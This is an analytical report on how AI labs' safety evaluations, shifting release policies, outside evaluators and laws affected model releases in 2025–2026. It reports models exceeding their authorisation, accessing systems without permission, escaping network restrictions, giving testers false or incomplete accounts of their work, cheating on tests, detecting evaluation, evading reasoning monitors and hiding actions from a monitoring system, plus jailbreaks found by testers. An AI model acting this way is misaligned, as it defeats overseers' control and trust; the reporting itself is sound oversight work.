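### GPT-6.1 Astra

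On the day that study appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also gave testers false accounts of what it had and had not done, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessors.

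An alignment test stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI had just released a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, so high capability alone did not prevent a release. GPT-6.1 was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, which customers value. Jain told CBS News that this persistence trades off against staying within scope. A model trained to push through obstacles may also try to get around a missing permission.

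Recent incidents probably made the result harder for OpenAI to ignore. Days earlier, one of its agents had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its agents had also accessed the websites of US government agencies and an Australian health statistics portal without authorisation. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI would have had no defence if it had released a model that it knew overstepped its authorisation and that model had then broken into a system.

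The timing also suited OpenAI, which confirmed the decision one day before its annual developer conference and a meeting between AI executives, President Trump and the Speaker of the House. Jain had already spoken to the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story. But if OpenAI had wanted only to look responsible, it could have announced a delay for further checks without telling customers that its newest model deceived people.

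Independent experts mostly welcomed the decision but could not check it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

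OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions of GPT-6. It planned to find the cause of the problem and correct it with further training that rewards the right behaviour. Barez warned that a model trained this way may do better on the tests that revealed a fault but still have the fault.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have had a much milder version of the fault, or OpenAI may have accepted what it had rejected in September. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same test, and the pass mark, to tell which.

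GPT-6.2 also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both changes make a good alignment score less reassuring. Other tests showed that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and OpenAI responded before launch by adjusting which high-risk requests the model would refuse. OpenAI also planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group that it approved separately.

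### Anthropic's paused releases

Anthropic's most recent delays are easy to confuse, because Amodei disclosed three of them in the same essay on 30 November:

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
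| Pretraining of the next model | Time to secure the weights and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed its latest model's public release by six weeks, but the passage he quotes from Amodei's essay gives no length for the pause on releases. He conflates two of the delays. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* and Scripps News both treat the postponed releases as separate from the six-week training delay.

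The two delays have different causes. No evaluation of the model can have caused the six-week delay, because a model has no abilities to test before pretraining, the first long stage of building it, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one caused the delay either, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

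Anthropic used the time to move staff from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring. Dozens had already moved, and well over 100 were to move in all. It also set up restricted computing systems to make its weights harder to steal, and reported fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

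The pause on general releases followed from a test of safeguards. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Capability therefore mattered indirectly, because Anthropic holds its classifiers to a higher standard as its models improve.

Amodei did not say what the standard was, how far the classifiers fell short, or which models were waiting. He seems to have meant something stricter than the minimum for classifiers in Anthropic's July policy. If so, Anthropic was going beyond its written rules, as it had with Mythos Preview, and outsiders cannot tell when it will consider the standard met. The pause did not stop every launch, since the company had kept updating Fable and Mythos in recent months, and Anthropic decides whether an update counts as a new frontier model.

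Anthropic had reasons to publicise these delays. Amodei presented its voluntary actions as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to turn into law, which include giving regulators the power to stop a model's training or deployment. But the disclosure also carried a commercial risk, because newly listed companies do not usually want to tell investors that their products will be late. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and its market value had since fallen from a first-day peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

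The delay to internal deployment is harder to explain as publicity, because limiting its own staff's use of a frontier model slows Anthropic's research and brings in no customers. Amodei did not name a test result that led to the delay, so the cause could be a finding about the model or a general wish for better monitoring. If outside evaluators working inside the company can confirm what happened, this delay may be better evidence than the more widely reported ones.

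### Publicity, computing capacity and competition

Outsiders know about most of these cases because a company chose to announce or confirm them. The known cases therefore overrepresent those that made the company look good, which makes publicity seem a more common motive than it is. The record probably also misses many small delays that evaluations caused, such as when a developer quietly moves a launch by two weeks to repair a classifier.

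An announcement's content gives some indication of whether the company was seeking publicity. A company that wants to advertise a model will stress how powerful it is, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It has less to gain from saying that a model misreports its work or that the company's classifiers are inadequate. Publicity is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the restrictions on GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, but a poor one for the shelving of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's pause in November.

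A shortage of computing capacity doesn't fit OpenAI's decision to open GPT-6 Astra to paying customers while restricting one kind of work, because a company short of capacity should ration all heavy use. It doesn't fit the open-weight model either, because other people would run that model on their own machines. A shortage could have contributed to Anthropic's pause on general releases, because new models attract more use and the company had been short of capacity in June. Amodei's stated reason is specific enough for an outside evaluator to check, but he has published no figures.

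A company loses more from delaying a model if customers leave for a competitor's newer one, and less if it has something better nearly ready. Assuming the same release date for GPT-6.2, GPT-6.1 would have been OpenAI's newest model for less than seven weeks if it had launched on 1 October, and for only 17 days if it had launched at the end of the month. GPT-6.2 was also a more attractive product. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises it mainly on efficiency and professional work. If OpenAI expected such a model by the end of the year, it gave up little by skipping GPT-6.1. The alignment result would still explain why OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1, but the decision would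 not show how much OpenAI would have given up to act on such a result.

A bad test result is also more likely to change what a company does if it is found before launch, because the company has much less to lose by refusing to launch a new model than by withdrawing an old one. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in about half of the tests OpenAI ran without safeguards, yet it was still in service when GPT-6 Astra launched. OpenAI could rely on its production safeguards, and argued that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But customers had also built products on Sol, which nobody had yet done with GPT-6.1.

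A withheld model can still be useful to its developer, as the unreleased Model 2 was to Anthropic and the base of GPT-6.1 is to OpenAI. The developer loses revenue but keeps most of the research value. A developer that restricts internal use loses some of the research value too. OpenAI's August pause on Astra work and Anthropic's limits on its own staff are therefore more convincing signs of concern than a cancelled launch.

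## Release rules rewritten as models approached them

A test result can trigger a release rule only if the rule is still in force. Anthropic has amended its policy eight times since September 2023. OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind and xAI have also rewritten theirs. Several of these changes took effect days before a launch.

Defenders of the changes say the companies were learning. They argue that nobody in 2023 knew where to put a capability threshold, and that companies should move thresholds they put in the wrong place. Critics suspect that the companies were avoiding rules that were about to constrain them. Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can check when it changed a rule, whether the change loosened the rule, what reason the company published and whether anyone outside the company had to agree.

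*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as a process in which an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, later compares its findings with them, and keeps improving the process as it learns. Amending a framework is therefore normal, but a company that changes its criteria while the findings are coming in can no longer use those criteria as a check on itself.

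| Date | Change | Nearest major launch | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic downgrades its autonomy threshold and tests less often | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Threshold too low; frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and adds a clause about rivals | o3, a day later | Other policies cover persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Theft by insiders adds little risk |
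| August 2025 | xAI removes cyber thresholds and makes some promises optional | Grok 4, the month before | No clear justification |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its thresholds less precise | Gemini 3 Pro, two months later | No clear justification |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month | Competitors might not pause |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines CB-2 | Claude Fable 5, two weeks later | Closer match to the threat |
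| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI-research threshold | Claude Opus 5, later that month | Threshold should capture runaway progress |

The table omits changes that only made the rules stricter, such as Anthropic's April 2026 decision to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Timing is weak evidence by itself, because these companies release models so often. If a company launches a model every two months and amends its policy at random times, about a quarter of the amendments will fall in the two weeks before a launch.

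### A threshold set too low

Anthropic's first rewrite, in October 2024, is the best example of a company revising a rule because it had learned more. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company chose this threshold before it understood the threats well, and later decided that the abilities it had in mind did not need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation.

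In hindsight, that decision looks mostly right. The company's tests had used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and by June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The old trigger would probably have fired long before anyone had evidence of catastrophic danger.

The same rewrite extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency. Anthropic admitted that it had missed the old deadline by three days and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The missed deadline gives some reason to be suspicious of the extension, but not much, because the breach was trivial and Anthropic reported it voluntarily. Anthropic also argued that staff had been repeating tests instead of improving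 them because the interval was so short.

Anthropic also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, which was less reassuring. It said its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them beforehand. Under the new rules, it had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company but also let it choose the evidence after seeing the results.

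### Changes just before a launch

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days after loosening ASL-3's security requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required it to defend model weights against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

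The company reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It thought employees hardly affected the risk because few of them could steal the weights. But one employee who stole and published the weights would permanently give everyone access to a model without safeguards.

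The amendment changed little if Anthropic could have met the stricter standard by launch day. Otherwise, it spared Anthropic from having to either adopt temporary measures offering the same assurance or hold the model back. The amendment's timing and its loosening of the standard are consistent with Anthropic trying to avoid a rule it could not meet, although the published reason was specific enough for outsiders to criticise.

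The change to CB-2 in May 2026 looks similar, but Anthropic had little to gain from escaping the rule. The change came two weeks before the launch of Claude Fable 5, which might well have crossed the threshold as previously worded. However, a CB-2 finding would mainly have required the company to extend its classifiers to more uses, which it did anyway, and to brief policymakers.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and barred the release of any model that still rated High after safeguards. OpenAI left persuasion to its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It had rated o1 and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, one level below High, so no release was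 known to be at risk of being blocked. But o3 came out the day after the change without a persuasion rating, and the framework could no longer block a later model for persuasion. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

Google DeepMind loosened other parts of its text in the same revision, according to a line-by-line comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The old threshold for automated AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company had said it would update safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, and now said it might. xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that it may do so, and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Either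 company may have kept its old practices, but without a log explaining the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether it made them because it had learned something or because it wanted more freedom.

### Rivals as a reason to do less

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, make the adjustment public, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

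Anthropic already had a clause of this kind. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company could lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision also allowed it to justify a deployment on the grounds that the model added little to the risk rivals had already created.

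The argument can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and another's stop 80. Attackers will mostly use the second company's model, so the first adds little danger by cutting its protection to 80. But if the second company then improves to 95, attackers can move to the first, and the improvement achieves little. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows this process. The promise offers little protection, however, if the rival has published a model's weights with no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be stronger.

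Companies that keep strict rules are at a disadvantage when competitors ignore them, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out. The clauses address this problem, but they also give a company a reason to relax its rules, whatever the results of evaluating its own model.

### The pledge to pause

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call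 it the policy's most significant update yet.

Before the amendment, Anthropic had to hold back a dangerous model until the safeguards were ready, unless its rivals' behaviour gave it a reason to relax that rule. Now it has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably careful. It is still free to stop developing a dangerous model, and in April it added a sentence confirming this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop if a rival had already released a comparable model.

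Anthropic's published reason was that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones set the pace. It also said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy, but it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old clause about rivals would have covered much of that situation, so Anthropic gave up the pledge before it needed to. The change was not very early, which weakens the possible defence that an early, open change is more honest than waiting for a crisis. Two weeks before, Anthropic had said that it was struggling to rule out having reached its threshold for automated AI research, and it already had the first of the Mythos-class models that it would soon withhold from the public.

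In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times, and had urged the commenter to hold the company to it. Both can be right, because the text permitted the change but some people had relied on assurances that went further.

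The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description fits most of the policy, though the duties to publish Risk Reports remain firm.

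The publication Transformer headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but nine months later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reported. Dropping the rule therefore did not end voluntary pauses, but outsiders now have less to compare the company's decisions with. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of why he expects the company to notice in time.

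### Automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has changed it in four of its seven later amendments. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher if it could dramatically speed up AI development.

At first the evidence came mainly from automated tests, in which a model attempted research and programming tasks. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to place the model below the lower level. None of them thought that better tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

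A survey was a reasonable next step because people who work with a model every day know things that a test misses. But even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17 per cent of staff disagreeing. They also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer, and they may have had different ideas of what replacing a colleague involves.

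If Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue publicly that it had addressed the risks of a misaligned model. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. In the current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

The remaining threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress, is much harder to reach and to measure. Version 3.0 described the doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress. In June it reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That figure alone does not show whether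 the pace of AI progress has doubled, because more code does not necessarily bring proportionally faster progress.

In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the pace of progress has doubled if the company achieves that in one year.

In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again, to exclude cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, tools that restored it to normal would not count, even though they doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself. The reason is coherent, but a laboratory could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold,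 and people might find that research just as hard to oversee.

Anthropic's next assessment, published in its August Risk Report, came close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR reviewed the report's section on AI research with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic had said that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, which in the policy's example would mean a gain of about 76 instead of 81. No one can measure AI progress that precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the narrower definition took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

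Anthropic then changed its position within weeks, in the documents it filed before listing its shares. On 2 November it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

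The evidence had moved from test scores to a staff survey, then to measured trends, and finally to forecasts. Forecasts have an advantage because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can hardly check the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

Anthropic said yes nine days before its shares began trading, when it could have used this latitude to keep saying no. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders also told investors that safe development might require slowing down. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the view that the company rewrote its rules to escape them.

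The finding also required less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. It commits the company to log and analyse its critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' behaviour systematically and develop an internal system that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of this system for biological weapons classifiers in October, ahead of schedule. Anthropic must also report on all this work, subject to review by at least one outside party. The duties to delay, however, still depend on competitors.

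### Who approves an amendment

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has indirect influence through the directors it appoints, but the policy gives nobody outside the company a veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can announce a looser rule and rely on it the same day.

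A company could remove much of the suspicion by judging each model under the rules in force when its tests began. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. It had announced after the Hugging Face break-in that it would rewrite its framework, but it still rated the model Critical under the existing thresholds.

Anthropic is considering another amendment, to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models. It told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. If the amendment turns that expectation into a limit, Anthropic will have tightened its rules just after meeting a threshold, whereas the view that it rewrites its rules to escape them predicts that it would loosen them at that point.

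## Outside testers, governments and laws

No outsider can veto a change to Anthropic's rules, and each developer decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. A test result might affect the release decision more if it came from someone with no stake in the launch, and more still if that person could stop the launch. Until late 2026, most outside testers could run tests but had no power over the release.

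### What outside testers can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and SecureBio need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, so the developer decides how much they see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

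With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model. The paper combines these into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information from the company | When it might suit |
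|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Under this scheme, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI was fairly generous. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

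METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but it still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

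Outside testers also often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If an expert looks for a universal jailbreak for 40 hours and finds none, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that an expert would need more than about 13 hours on average to find one, assuming the chance is the same every hour. The 1,000 hours of testing that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5 would raise that minimum to about 330 hours. A week of testing can therefore find a serious weakness but gives little assurance that none exists.

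Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers who see a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and those who receive a version without refusals could misuse it. Testers can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do.

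The developer often also controls what testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September with 10 business days of API access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Yet in the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic cites external testing as consistent with its own finding that the model was still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. That may be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation that the model was below the threshold.

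### After an outside tester finds a problem

Outside testing has led to changes in safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven universal jailbreaks that AISI found in ChatGPT agent. AISI later tested GPT-5.5, which could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours.

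OpenAI changed the safeguards and said other outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. AISI's work affected the safeguards, but there is no sign it affected the launch date. The same was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI launched even though AISI had built a jailbreak that worked on most of a set of forbidden requests.

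This pattern makes commercial sense, because a company can often fix a jailbreak within days, whereas delaying a release costs it revenue. But checking the fix also takes time, and if the company makes it just before launch, the outsiders who found the jailbreak may have no chance to try again.

SecureBio's results may have affected how OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's ten hard biology questions gave the clearest sign that the agent was better than o3, and OpenAI treated the agent as High. But OpenAI also relied on its own tests and on specialists' opinions, so the effect of SecureBio's results is impossible to isolate.

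METR has published findings unfavorable to a developer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Even so, the risk could have been low. METR published the review in May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it could not have affected the launch.

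METR published its next review of the same subject at a more useful time, on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The review may have influenced that finding, but Anthropic gave other reasons for it, and the finding did not require the company to delay a release.

An outsider's finding helped take one model off the market. According to Buntz, the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and the model was still unavailable two weeks later. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 may have been at least as serious, but AISI had no power to stop the release.

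### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These evaluators could read internal records and question staff, so they might learn whether a company had ignored an evaluation result or changed a decision because of one.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

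METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, though Anthropic may give SecureBio more access later.

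OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement for three weeks in July and August, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs.

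On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The table compares the agreements' terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; it may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions |
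| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, for agreed models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
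| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests that follow training | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms give evaluators much less access than employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm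 something, Apollo may say so.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised much more. The three are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

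Transluce may come closest to checking whether evaluation results affect releases. In early 2027, Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that would include information on how these results inform release decisions.

### What laws and agreements require

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks this reveals. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual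 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. They can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

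The Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators' access must be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three levels of access. On their reading, black-box access with minimal information could count as best practice.

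American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require any particular test, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework.

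SB 53 turns a voluntary if-then commitment into a legal duty, which gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. A company could then leave its strictest promises out of the document that the state enforces.

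New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped that ban and largely follows California's approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California and New York laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

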